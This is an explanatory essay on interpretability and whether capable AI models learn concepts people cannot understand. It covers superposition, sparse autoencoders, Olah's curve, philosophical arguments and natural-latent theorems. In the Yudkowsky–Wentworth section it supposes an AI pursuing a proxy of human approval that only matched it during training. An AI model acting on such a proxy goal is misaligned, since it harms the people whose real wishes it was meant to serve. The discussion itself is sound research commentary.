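# Alien Abstractions: Can People Understand the Concepts That Capable AI Models Learn?

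## What it means for a learned concept to be beyond human grasp

An alien abstraction is a concept that a trained AI model relies on and that has no counterpart among human concepts. A concept here is a reusable way for a mind or model to group or summarise cases in order to predict or decide. An abstraction is a concept that keeps some information about a system and discards the rest. For example, "traffic jam" keeps the density of the cars and discards their colours.

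Developers choose a model's training data and procedure, but nobody specifies which concepts the model should learn. In almost all cases the developers do not understand the mechanisms that result, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Interpretability research tries to recover those mechanisms. Its success depends partly on whether people can understand the concepts it finds, and saying that people cannot understand a concept can mean several different things.

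### Representations and features

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues examined individual neurons of InceptionV1 in *Zoom In* (2020). InceptionV1 is an image classifier, a network that guesses what a photograph shows. The photograph enters as a grid of pixel values and passes through layers of neurons. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the numbers in the layer before. A representation is the pattern of activations by which the model encodes an input. It is a list of numbers, so one can picture it as a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron in the layer.

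A feature is a property of the input that the model encodes internally, often as a direction in the space of its neurons' activations. Sometimes the direction coincides with a single neuron. An early layer of InceptionV1 contains a family of neurons that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each to a different orientation, and a later layer contains a neuron that responds to dog heads at any angle. In other cases the direction involves many neurons, and the model encodes "furry" by how far its activations lie along that direction. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models encode high-level concepts as directions. It holds for many features, though Sharkey and colleagues cite models in which it fails for some.

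### Why one neuron carries several features

One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether these share some subtle visual quality, Olah and colleagues generated images that excite the neuron as strongly as possible. The images showed cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with nothing in common. Such neurons, called polysemantic, make a network hard to interpret because a connection between two neurons that each respond to five things could represent any of 25 relationships.

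The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Photographs have more properties worth tracking than a layer has neurons, so each feature cannot have its own neuron, which *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) attributes to the pigeonhole principle.

Features can share a neuron with little error if they rarely appear together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example, adapted here to cats and cars. Suppose a layer holds a single number, and that cat faces and car fronts each appear in 1% of photographs, independently. A cat face adds 1 to the number and a car front subtracts 1, so +1 is read as a cat, −1 as a car, and 0 as neither. This reading is wrong only when a photograph contains both, about once in 10,000 photographs, because the two cancel to 0. In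 general, if each feature appears with probability $p$, this readout recovers a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, which is about 99% here. However, it needs a threshold to separate positive from negative. A purely linear readout recovers at most half the variance, however rare the features are, so a readout that is too simple can miss a feature that the model encodes.

Real layers have many dimensions, and features share them as nearly perpendicular directions, so each interferes only slightly with the rest. The number of such directions that can fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and current models have far more than 100 dimensions. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, quote a popular figure of 100,000 directions in 100 dimensions, all within two degrees of perpendicular. That figure is too high,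 because the Welch bound implies that at least one pair among so many must be more than five degrees from perpendicular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks learn such arrangements in training when most features are absent from most inputs, and conjectured that real networks are noisy simulations of larger, sparser ones.

Superposition is probably not the only cause of mixed neurons. If two perpendicular features lie at 45 degrees to the two neurons that carry them, both neurons respond to both features, even though the features do not overlap. Training can also favour mixing directly, because a mixed neuron can give a lower loss. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a language model with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different next word. If the neuron fires for only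 one feature, the model can predict the next word with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise has to split its probability evenly among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two of the four features, the model always splits its probability between two words, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.7.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

If neurons are the wrong unit, researchers need a way to find the directions. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers run the model on a great many inputs and record the activations of one layer. The autoencoder's first half converts each recorded list into a much longer list of scores, one per dictionary entry, and sets negative scores to zero. Its second half multiplies each score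 by that entry's direction and adds up the results, to get back as close as possible to the original activations:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $x$ is the recorded list of activations, $b$ is a fixed offset, $d_i$ is the direction of entry $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is its score. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the scores. The second penalty keeps the autoencoder from copying the activations into its larger middle layer. It pushes most scores to zero on any given input, so the few that remain have to reconstruct the whole list. In the layer that holds the cat-and-car neuron, the autoencoder would ideally learn separate entries for cat faces, cat legs and car fronts.

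Bricken and colleagues tried this on a small language model with a layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion recorded activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and studied one dictionary of 4,096 closely. They argue that a typical feature in that dictionary is interpretable, but leave open whether the model is really composed of such features or whether the features are a convenient description after the fact.

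The entries come without names, so a person or another model looks at the inputs that score highest on each entry and labels it with a word or phrase. These labels can be wrong, and the dictionaries themselves have known faults, such as splitting one feature into several entries.

### Four ways a concept can escape people

The microscope strategy is to train a powerful model, inspect what it has learned, and act on what people learn from the inspection instead of deploying the model. The model's knowledge then affects the world only through people, so the strategy's usefulness depends on how much they can understand of what they find.

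A concept may be too long, or have too many parts, to hold in mind. A child can understand any line of a national railway timetable, but nobody has the whole timetable in their head. The post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a colleague's account of what the lead author of *Zoom In* believes, describes interpretability as turning a network back into readable code, though the code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Dictionaries already reach such lengths. Shi and colleagues report that the one researchers trained on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet has roughly 12 million entries that ever fire, although many probably overlap, so this is not a count of distinct features. Reading the labels alone, at ten seconds each, would take one person more than sixteen working years. Time, notes and division of labour all help with length, although the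 resulting understanding may belong to a team rather than to any one member.

Other concepts are unfamiliar but learnable. An English speaker new to Mandarin hears "ma" in four different tones as the same syllable, but after some practice hears four words. Similarly, the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 initially confused Olah and colleagues. These neurons respond when one side of a patch is full of fine detail and the other side is smooth. This helps detect the edges of objects, because the background of a photograph is often out of focus. Nobody had predicted the feature, but it is easy to explain. A concept's initial strangeness is therefore weak evidence that people can't understand it.

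People can put some concepts into human terms only by losing part of their meaning. A witness who could pick the right face out of a thousand might tell the police "fifties, round, thin eyebrows", which fits many people. The label "curve detector" loses only a little. The neurons it describes also respond slightly to lines perpendicular to the curve, and they respond more strongly when the two sides of the curve differ in colour. Adding those two details repairs most of the loss. It would be more worrying if no manageable list of details could capture a concept's boundary, so that each addition corrected the description for some inputs and left it wrong for others. Sharkey and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers tried to remove knowledge from a model using its dictionary entries and found that the entries did not quite match the human concepts. How much such a loss matters depends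 on whether the missing part affects anything people care about.

Finally, a concept might be impossible in principle for humans to grasp. A dog can learn that the lead means a walk, but no amount of training will teach it "the Tuesday after next". Some concepts may be out of reach for people in the same way. This is by far the strongest of the four claims and the hardest to establish, because even if everyone who has tried to learn a concept has failed, the concept may be learnable but nobody has yet found a good way to teach it.

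People who talk of "alien concepts" often don't say which of these they mean. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah expects models to become easier to interpret as they improve, until around human level, and then harder as they move on to "still crisp but now quite alien concepts". The post supports the predicted rise in interpretability by observing that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than the weaker classifier AlexNet, but the predicted fall is a guess. Interpretability would fall whether the new concepts were merely unfamiliar and slow to learn or permanently closed to people, though the consequences would be very different. The post's author suspects that the fall would shrink or vanish if the person inspecting the model had AI assistance, which fits concepts that are long or unfamiliar better than concepts that are closed to people.

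### Three tests of understanding

Whether someone has grasped a concept also depends on what they are asked to do with it. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to achieve other practical goals, such as controlling it. For a single concept, this means testing whether a person can predict when it applies, including on new inputs, and whether they can use it to change what the model does. A further test is whether they can explain how the model computes the concept and why it helps with the task.

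A person can predict and control a feature without knowing how the network computes it. Beckmann and Queloz recount experiments on a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature is active on varied descriptions of the bridge, in several languages and in images, and it reaches its strongest activations only when the bridge is present. A person who knows the label can therefore predict fairly well when the feature will be strongly active. They can also use it to change the model's behaviour. When researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum activation and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Yet the same person may have no idea how the network gets from a phrase in Japanese, or from a patch of orange pixels, to this feature.

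The curve detectors show what it takes to pass all three. Olah and colleagues used the weights feeding these neurons to work out how they detect curves, and found that later neurons for circles and spirals use the results as expected. They then used this explanation to set a replacement's weights by hand, and the replacement came close to mimicking the original, though they note that many smaller weights remain unexplained. For the strongest claims about a feature, Shi and colleagues similarly require an explanation to predict the results of changes that were not used to develop it, which is a good guard against explanations that merely sound right.

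Prediction does not guarantee control either. One autoencoder that Shi and colleagues discuss devoted 593 dictionary entries to the neighbourhood of a single direction, along which the activations varied a great deal. When researchers scrambled that direction from the second word fragment onwards, the model's output barely changed. Someone could predict activity along it perfectly and still be unable to use it to control the model. Even directions chosen for control are unreliable. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied adding a learned direction to a model's activations to push its behaviour one way. This works on average, but on some inputs it has no effect or the opposite effect, and some behaviours hardly respond. Braun suggests that this happens because a single straight direction is often too simple to represent what the model has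 learned.

People can also explain things they can't predict. A meteorologist can explain in detail how thunderstorms form and still not know whether one will hit a particular village on Saturday. Similarly, someone who knows exactly how a curve detector works may have to run the arithmetic to find out how it responds to a smudged photograph.

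## Philosophical and computational arguments that capable learners outgrow human concepts

Olah drew the curve behind his forecast for a talk around 2017, and Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, published it in 2019 in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. The curve is a memorable picture of how models might outgrow human concepts, but it has very little support. A better argument for the same conclusion starts from the limits of human minds.

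### Olah's curve

The curve plots how easily people can interpret a model against how strong the model is. It starts high, with models such as linear regression, in which each coefficient gives the change in the prediction when one input rises by one unit. It then dips because middling models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused ones that only roughly match them. A weak classifier might use some mixture of fur, grass and collars in place of "dog". The rest of the curve is a forecast that interpretability will rise until models reach around human level, then fall as their concepts become alien.

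Olah listed his evidence in a comment on the forum post *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*. A model that reads handwritten digits is easy to understand if it has no layer between the pixels and the answer, and very hard to understand if it has one. Large networks for small images are perhaps slightly easier, and models continue to get easier to understand through AlexNet to InceptionV1. He calls these observations qualitative and unsystematic, and asks people not to take the graph too seriously. The observations cover only the graph's dip and climb, not its final descent.

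Even the rise in interpretability has other possible explanations, several of which Olah suggests himself. The weaker models may have memorised quirks of their training images, which would make their features hard to interpret. The stronger models may have less superposition. Or the trend may be specific to vision. If any of these explanations is right, the rise doesn't show that concepts become more human as models improve, and there is no particular reason for the trend to reverse at human level.

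Language models already seem to break the pattern. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, notes in the same discussion that tiny language models are easier to interpret than large ones, whereas tiny image models are very hard to interpret. One possible reply is that even the large language models are still heading into the dip. Another commenter suggests plotting the total amount of a model's ability that people can explain instead of the share. People may understand nearly everything a tiny model does, but it does very little. As models grow, the share could fall while the amount rises, so "more interpretable" needs a definition before anyone can test the curve. Later experiments have tried to measure whether larger models are easier to interpret.

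The curve also conflates how familiar a concept is with how hard it is to find. Even if a model used only human concepts, people might be unable to find them inside it. In a review posted under *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, Daniel Filan notes that humans easily understand human concepts, yet neuroscientists struggle to recover them from the brain's wiring.

Olah's comments under the same post clarify what he meant by "alien". A commenter asked where AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go far better than any person, would sit on the curve. Olah replied that he could only speculate without examining it, but that it must have abstractions human players lack. He hoped people could understand them with effort, and described the downward slope as abstractions that "take more and more effort to understand". So he predicts concepts that are unfamiliar and increasingly hard to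 learn, but not ones that people could never understand.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that no single axis can place every model either below or above human level, as the curve requires. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Any weighting that reduces the many kinds of goals and environments to one score is arbitrary, because an equally plausible weighting would rank the same systems differently. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence" that combines superhuman abilities with errors few humans would make, sometimes within a single domain.

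If this view is right, a model can have confused concepts in one area, human ones in another and alien ones in a third. It can also reach superhuman performance without first learning human concepts, just as bats and insects evolved flight separately and with very different wings.

Image classifiers already show some of this. An imperceptible change to a photograph may lead a classifier to mistake one object for another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer the interpretation of Andrew Ilyas and colleagues to the usual one, that the classifier never understood the object. The experiments by Ilyas and colleagues indicated that classifiers respond consistently to features in the image that people can't see. These classifiers were far from superhuman overall, so a model can rely on alien features long before it reaches the right-hand end of Olah's curve.

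*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay that reproduces the curve, suggests treating different kinds of concept separately. It calls the final descent unlikely for everyday objects. Once a model can reliably pick out dogs, there may be no better way to predict what people call a dog than to use the features people use. But a capable AI would probably replace some theoretical concepts, such as those in physics, because people have replaced their own fundamental physics several times since the ancient Greeks while keeping roughly the same idea of a dog. The essay also predicts new concepts for special purposes, like "pawn", which nobody would have invented without first inventing chess.

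This is more plausible than one curve for everything. But the claim about dogs holds only if the model's task is to match the human category. A model that predicts how rabies spreads might do better with a category that includes some dogs, most foxes and a few bats.

### The resource argument

Every distinction takes effort to learn, store and use. People can hold only a handful of items in working memory and sense only part of their surroundings, and they have one lifetime to gather data. With these limits, they can keep only the distinctions that are worth the effort. A learner with more memory, other inputs and more data needs less effort for each distinction. It therefore benefits from keeping some that people must discard, and the concepts it builds from them will have no human counterpart.

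*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) provides much of the support for the view that capable learners outgrow human concepts. It derives several features of human thought from limits on time, computation and communication. A person has to learn everything from less than a million hours of experience. The language model GPT-3 trained on over 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words), which would take more than 5,000 years to say aloud.

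More data can reveal differences too small for one person to detect from experience. Suppose a drug helps 52% of patients who have some trait and 48% of those who don't. A doctor who has treated 100 of each can't detect the difference, because the standard error of the gap is about 7 percentage points. With records of 100,000 of each, the standard error is about 0.2 points, and the 4-point gap is obvious. Twenty such traits can combine in about a million ways, and a model could adjust its prediction for many of these combinations. The doctor could understand any one of these adjustments if told about it, but she couldn't remember them all.

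People break a problem into subgoals because they lack the computation to plan all the way to the end. *Less is More* (2025) similarly traces the human habit of organising knowledge into levels of abstraction to the brain's limited capacity. Griffiths argues that subgoals become unnecessary with enough computation, which would explain why Go experts found some AI moves alien. The experts looked for a purpose behind moves whose only justification was a small expected advantage many moves later.

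His other example is the Rubik's cube. The fastest human methods take around 50 moves and rely on a few dozen to a few hundred memorised sequences, which fit in a booklet. A computer can solve any position in at most 20 moves by looking up the answer in a huge table. The table is better than any human method, but it contains no strange concepts for people to grasp, because a system with enough resources can sometimes do without concepts altogether.

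The premise most likely to be false is that the discarded distinctions are worth keeping. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but an engineer who knows its temperature and the amount of gas can predict the pressure about as well as one who knows the path of every molecule. If most of the world is like this, extra memory will improve predictions only a little, and very different learners will settle on the same few summaries, as the natural abstraction hypothesis claims. Researchers have used theorems about natural latents to try to establish when the hypothesis must hold. The resource argument is stronger for medicine than for gases because, as in the drug example, many small causes add up and none of them makes the others irrelevant, so extra resources keep improving predictions.

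Models have limits too. Superposition suggests that they have more features to track than room to track them in. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* points out that better concepts can take more computation to use, as quantum mechanics would if it were used to aim a cannon. The essay predicts that this will matter less as models improve, and adds that a new concept can also make problems much easier. Such a concept might well help people too once they had learned it, as place-value numerals made multiplication easier for people who had used Roman numerals.

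*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) takes the resource argument much further, concluding that interpretability for a fixed observer must fall as predictive accuracy approaches its limit. It argues that a person can understand a Go program's move only by breaking it into a chain of steps, each simple enough for a human brain, and that no such chain exists if the program's strategy is irreducibly complex.

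The resource argument supports the claim that some accurate strategies have no short explanation. It gives good reason to expect concepts that are too long for people to hold in mind, and descriptions that lose something when people shorten them. It gives much less reason to expect concepts that people could not grasp with any amount of time and help. Any calculation a network makes is already a chain of simple operations, such as multiplication and addition, and a person could check each one, though the chain may be extremely long. Accuracy and simplicity can also improve together. Kepler's ellipses predicted the planets better than the older systems of circles upon circles, and they are easier to describe.

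### Whether any concept is closed to people

A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to grasping that property. This standard definition comes from the philosopher Colin McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, but electrons are still real. McGinn also imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives. It could never think of atoms, and though it might notice that some things need explaining, it would always be puzzled by them.

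McGinn thinks people are in this position with consciousness. He argues that some property of the brain explains it, but that neither introspection nor brain science can lead us to a concept of that property. He admits that a long record of failure is "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive". He concedes, for example, that John Locke now looks wrong to have believed that the true science of matter was forever beyond human minds. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object that a theory people find psychologically hard to grasp may still be one they can represent.

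McGinn's argument makes it a real possibility that some concepts are closed to human minds, since evolution is unlikely to have equipped us to grasp every concept. But we cannot use it to tell whether a particular feature of a model is closed to us or just difficult. His clearest human example is a person born blind, who he says cannot grasp the concept of a visual experience of red. That person can still learn that ripe tomatoes are red, sort them with a colour sensor, and explain how the sensor works. Someone inspecting a model could manage with a similar understanding of a concept they cannot fully grasp.

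Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) make the newest version of the strong claim in *Xeno-Interpretability*. They define xeno-representations as distinctions that a model uses and for which no adequate human concept exists. They separate these from superhuman abilities, hostile goals and ideas nobody would have thought of, all of which people could still describe. They use a counting argument to show that xeno-representations could exist. Descriptions are finite strings of symbols, so one could in principle list them all. If a model's internal states form an infinite space, its possible properties (the ways of sorting those states into two groups) are too numerous to list, so there are more properties than descriptions.

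That is correct, but it shows little about trained models in particular, because a thermometer with infinitely many possible readings also has more possible properties than there are descriptions. More importantly, every property that a trained model computes has a finite description, namely the model's weights and the code that runs them, so the model computes none of the indescribable properties. Pierucci and colleagues treat it as an empirical question whether models use any distinctions beyond human concepts. Their more useful point is that researchers can locate, measure and change a feature before anyone knows what it means.

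### Davidson on untranslatable schemes

The philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that talk of wholly alien concepts makes sense. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1974) ties concepts to language, so that two conceptual schemes differ only if speakers cannot translate one language into the other. An alien scheme would then consist of sentences that are mostly true but impossible to translate. But to say when a foreign sentence is true, we have to state the condition in our own language. For example, "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. Davidson concludes that we have no grasp of truth independent of translation, and so no test that could show that a scheme is true but untranslatable.

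Davidson treats partial failures differently. An interpreter has to start by assuming that the speaker is right about most things. If a friend with good eyesight points at a passing ketch (a kind of sailing boat) and admires the "yawl" (a similar kind), the sensible conclusion is that he uses the word differently. You can notice the mismatch only because you both agree on so much else about boats. Davidson allows that one language may have a simple term with no equivalent expression in another, provided the two languages have plenty in common.

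Davidson's argument counts only against the idea of a model whose concepts are all alien, but an alien abstraction only has to be a single concept with no human counterpart. A language model trained on human writing shares a large background with people, so the argument allows it to have individual concepts that people can translate only with loss, or not at all.

Davidson's argument may not carry over from speakers to networks. His interpreter can only observe the speaker's behaviour, whereas researchers can look inside a network and intervene on its features without translating anything. They could find a direction that reliably changes the model's predictions but that nobody can put into words. A follower of Davidson might reply that this direction is only a mechanism, and that calling it a concept requires some idea of what it is about. People would still have reason to care about it,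 because it affects what the model does.

### Deutsch on universal explanation

The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view to McGinn's. The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. In a passage from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, quoted in the forum post *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, Deutsch replies that if the obstacle is speed or memory, computers can remove it, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If it is anything else, he argues, Rees is claiming that the world can't be explained, which Deutsch considers little better than an appeal to the supernatural.

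Deutsch goes into more detail in *David Deutsch*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He argues that brains can run any program, given enough time and memory, and that people can add to both. If another being had special hardware for some kind of thought, that hardware would still be a computer, and people could build an equivalent and attach it to themselves. Patel asks whether this means that everyone could learn quantum computing, including adults who can't find the expiry date on a driving licence. Deutsch says yes, barring brain damage. He compares these adults to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work.

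The second half of the dilemma doesn't work. As McGinn holds, some other mind may still be able to explain a world that people can't, and nothing about that is supernatural.

The first half is stronger, but it proves less than Deutsch needs, because running a program isn't the same as understanding it. A child in kindergarten could learn to follow the rules of Boolean logic without knowing what they were for. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and needs roughly one multiplication per weight to produce a token. Someone who did one multiplication every ten seconds, without stopping, would need about 55,000 years to produce a single token. They would have predicted the model's output perfectly but might have no idea why it came out that way. A commenter on *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* grants that brain add-ons might let a future self understand anything, but doubts that this future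 self could explain it to the present one.

Deutsch's argument helps with concepts that are merely long or unfamiliar. For concepts that seem closed to human minds, it suggests changing the person, which is little help to someone who has to decide next month whether a model is safe. It also doesn't guarantee that a long description can be shortened without loss.

### Yudkowsky and Wentworth

AI safety researchers have a practical version of the same disagreement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, wrote in 2022 that AI is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". John Wentworth, who researches the natural abstraction hypothesis, expects AI concepts to overlap much more with human ones. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth guesses that this difference accounts for most of their other disagreements. He gives Yudkowsky's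 side a 10–20% chance of being basically right.

Wentworth says that if the natural abstraction hypothesis fails badly, human concepts may have no faithful translation into an AI's ontology (its whole stock of concepts), or the translation may be too long to fit inside the AI. An instruction to keep humans safe would then refer to something that only resembles what people mean by "humans", and interpretability research would find rough correlations that fail in new situations. Wentworth calls this version oversimplified. In the more realistic version, a translation exists but is long, so developers would need great precision to instil it.

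Yudkowsky's reply under the post is milder than his line from 2022. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects less overlap in concepts about what one can do with things, and much less in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. His example is "easy to understand". An AI that doesn't experience effort might instead sort problems by how well seven different categories of methods work on them. He regards human values and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it) as heavily reflective. He also suspects that he and Wentworth disagree more about whether developers can reliably point an AI at any goal at all. Wentworth doubts that they disagree much there, because he doesn't expect current training methods to manage it either.

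Yudkowsky describes his imaginary AI's substitute for "easy to understand" in a single sentence. The concept is unfamiliar, but a person who knew the seven categories could probably learn to apply it. He mainly worries that the AI would lack a human concept, which is a different problem from people being unable to grasp one of the AI's.

Wentworth's best-known example, which has the same feature, is an imagined AI that models the whole world directly in quantum fields. It can predict people perfectly because its model includes every particle in them, but it doesn't use concepts such as person, company or promise. One commenter objects that such a capable system could easily work out what humans mean by "company" whenever it needed to. Wentworth, playing devil's advocate, asks why it would do so when it could just predict which sounds from its loudspeaker would achieve its goal. Another commenter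 says the problem would arise when there was no human to predict. The AI would then have to work out what a person would have approved of from a proxy, expressed in quantum fields, that had only happened to match human approval during training.

Physicists invented quantum field theory, so people can understand every basic concept the imaginary AI uses. But even people who had read its laws in a textbook could be unable to follow its reasoning about a traffic jam, because the calculation would be far too long. The example shows that an AI could do without human concepts such as "company", and that translating them into its terms could be impractical, but not that an AI would have concepts beyond human understanding.

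Wentworth says that presumably nobody expects a real AI to work this way. One reason is that it would take too much memory. An ordinary computer would generally need to store more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe to represent the exact state of just 300 quantum particles with two possible states each. Any real learner therefore has to summarise, and it is an open question how far the world determines which summaries it uses.

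## Theorems on when two learners must share a concept

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that many different learners in the same world will learn roughly the same high-level concepts. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) splits it into three parts. The first is that for most physical systems, all the information that matters far from the system fits in a summary much smaller than the system. The second is that people use these summaries in everyday thought and language, and the third is that a wide variety of other learners use approximately the same ones.

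A spinning gear is as easy to summarise as a litre of air. It affects the rest of the machine almost entirely through its rotation speed, which anyone could work out from a small patch of the gear. Noise hides the jiggling of a single atom, so that motion can't be detected a few centimetres away.

In *Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's work, Lang, Jenner and Chan (2023) divide the hypothesis into narrower subclaims. One is that natural abstractions are separate, with gaps between them. A learner could track a gear's speed and its temperature, or it could track the speed plus three times the temperature, or any other blend. If every learner chose its own blend, they would have little in common. Another subclaim is that any general-purpose learner can pick up any natural abstraction once it becomes relevant, just as a person who has never seen snow can learn what it is after a few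 snowfalls. If that is true, the natural abstractions of a powerful AI would not be "fundamentally alien" to people, although some might contain more detail than a human brain can hold.

A theorem can show which concepts two learners must share if they meet certain conditions, but researchers still have to find out whether real learners, such as trained networks, meet those conditions.

### Mediation and redundancy

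The main result comes from Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of the same two observable things, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and their models make identical predictions about them:

$$P[X_1, X_2 \mid M^A] = P[X_1, X_2 \mid M^B]$$

Each model also contains a latent variable, a quantity that the agent doesn't observe directly but posits to explain the observations. Alice's latent can be quite different from Bob's, because very different explanations can lead to the same predictions. Whether Alice can be sure that Bob's latent contains hers depends on two conditions.

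A latent $\Lambda$ mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$ if it accounts for everything that links them. Once you know $\Lambda$, learning $X_1$ tells you nothing more about $X_2$:

$$P[X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda] = P[X_1 \mid \Lambda]\, P[X_2 \mid \Lambda]$$

For example, if someone rolls a loaded die many times, the early rolls help you predict the later ones only by helping you work out how the die is loaded, so they don't help if you already know.

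A latent $\Lambda$ is redundant if you can work it out from $X_1$ alone and also from $X_2$ alone. For example, a bicycle's colour is redundant across two patches of a photograph of its frame, since you can see it in either patch. This means $H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0$, where the entropy $H(\Lambda \mid X_i)$ is the average uncertainty about $\Lambda$, in bits, that remains once you know $X_i$. A fair coin toss that you haven't seen has one bit of uncertainty.

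A natural latent both mediates and is redundant. Few real concepts meet either condition perfectly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure how far a latent falls short. The mediation error is the information that $X_1$ and $X_2$ still share once you know the latent. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about the latent that remains after you see only one of the two observables, whichever leaves more.

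### The theorem

Wentworth and Lorell prove that any latent that mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$ determines any latent that is redundant across them. Intuitively, a mediator is the only channel between the two variables, so a fact that can be learned from either variable alone must have passed through it.

To prove the exact case, let $\Lambda$ be the mediator and $\Lambda'$ the redundant latent. Because $\Lambda'$ is redundant, one can calculate it from $X_1$ alone or from $X_2$ alone, and the two answers always match. But given $\Lambda$, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so the two answers are independent too. Two quantities that always match can be independent only if neither varies. So given $\Lambda$, only one value of $\Lambda'$ is possible, which means that $\Lambda'$ is a function of $\Lambda$.

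If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the conclusion:

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, then does the same again. The bias mediates perfectly between the two batches. The majority side in the first batch is nearly redundant because the second batch almost always has the same majority, leaving an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty. The theorem implies that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority side. The true figure is about 0.04, so the bound is loose here but still useful.

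The result about translation follows. If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, and Bob's latent mediates, so his determines hers. Now suppose Alice wants a guarantee that any mediating latent Bob uses will determine hers. Bob could use $X_1$ itself, since $X_1$ accounts for everything it can reveal about $X_2$, or he could use $X_2$. Alice's latent must then be a function of each of them separately, which is what redundancy means. So she has the guarantee if and only if her latent is natural. If both agents' latents are natural, each determines the other, and they carry the same information.

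### An example that works and one that fails

The temperature of a gas is close to an ideal natural latent. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the motions of all the molecules in two small, well-separated regions of a sealed container of air that has settled to an even temperature. A cubic millimetre of air contains about 25 million billion molecules, and one could estimate the temperature from their average energy to within a few millionths of a degree. Redundancy therefore holds, because either region is enough to determine the temperature. Mediation holds because each molecule collides billions of times a second, and these chaotic collisions destroy any other link between distant regions. If an alien physicist's latents explain why the two regions resemble each other, they must determine the temperature, even if she has never thought of temperature.

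Weather in neighbouring towns is much less obliging. Suppose that it rains on half of all days in each of two towns, and that their weather matches on 90% of days. Alice takes the weather in the first town as her latent. This mediates perfectly, but someone who sees only the second town will guess it wrong one day in ten, which leaves a redundancy error of

$$-0.1 \log_2 0.1 - 0.9 \log_2 0.9 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

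She could instead use a constant, which amounts to having no latent. A constant is perfectly redundant because its value is already known. But it explains none of the link between the towns, so the mediation error is all the information the towns share, 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits.

Other latents do better, but none does well. Alice could posit a hidden weather system, with each town's weather independently differing from it on 5.3% of days. This predicts the same 90% match and has no mediation error, but its redundancy error is about 0.30 bits. The best compromise is the latent "it is raining in both towns" (or "in neither"). Its mediation error is under 0.01 bits, but its redundancy error is 0.23 bits, and no latent has both errors below 0.23.

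If Alice uses the first town's weather and Bob uses the second's, both latents mediate perfectly and both agents make identical predictions, but the latents have different values on one day in ten. Neither agent has made a mistake, and the latents aren't hard to understand. So the lack of a guarantee that two agents share a concept doesn't suggest that either concept is alien, only that different concepts can support the same predictions.

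### Which way the guarantee runs

To apply the theorem to AI, let Alice be a person and Bob a trained model. If the person's concept is natural, and the model's latents explain the link between the same two observables, then the person's concept is a function of the model's latents. This is encouraging for efforts to find particular human concepts inside a model, and some safety arguments rely on it.

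The theorem doesn't limit what else the model's latents contain. For the gas, a model could use a latent that lists the temperature along with the position and velocity of every molecule in the first region. This latent mediates, and a person can read the temperature from it, but the temperature reveals almost nothing about the rest of the list. In general, a natural latent is the smallest mediator, and a model can use a larger one whose extra contents correspond to nothing in human thought.

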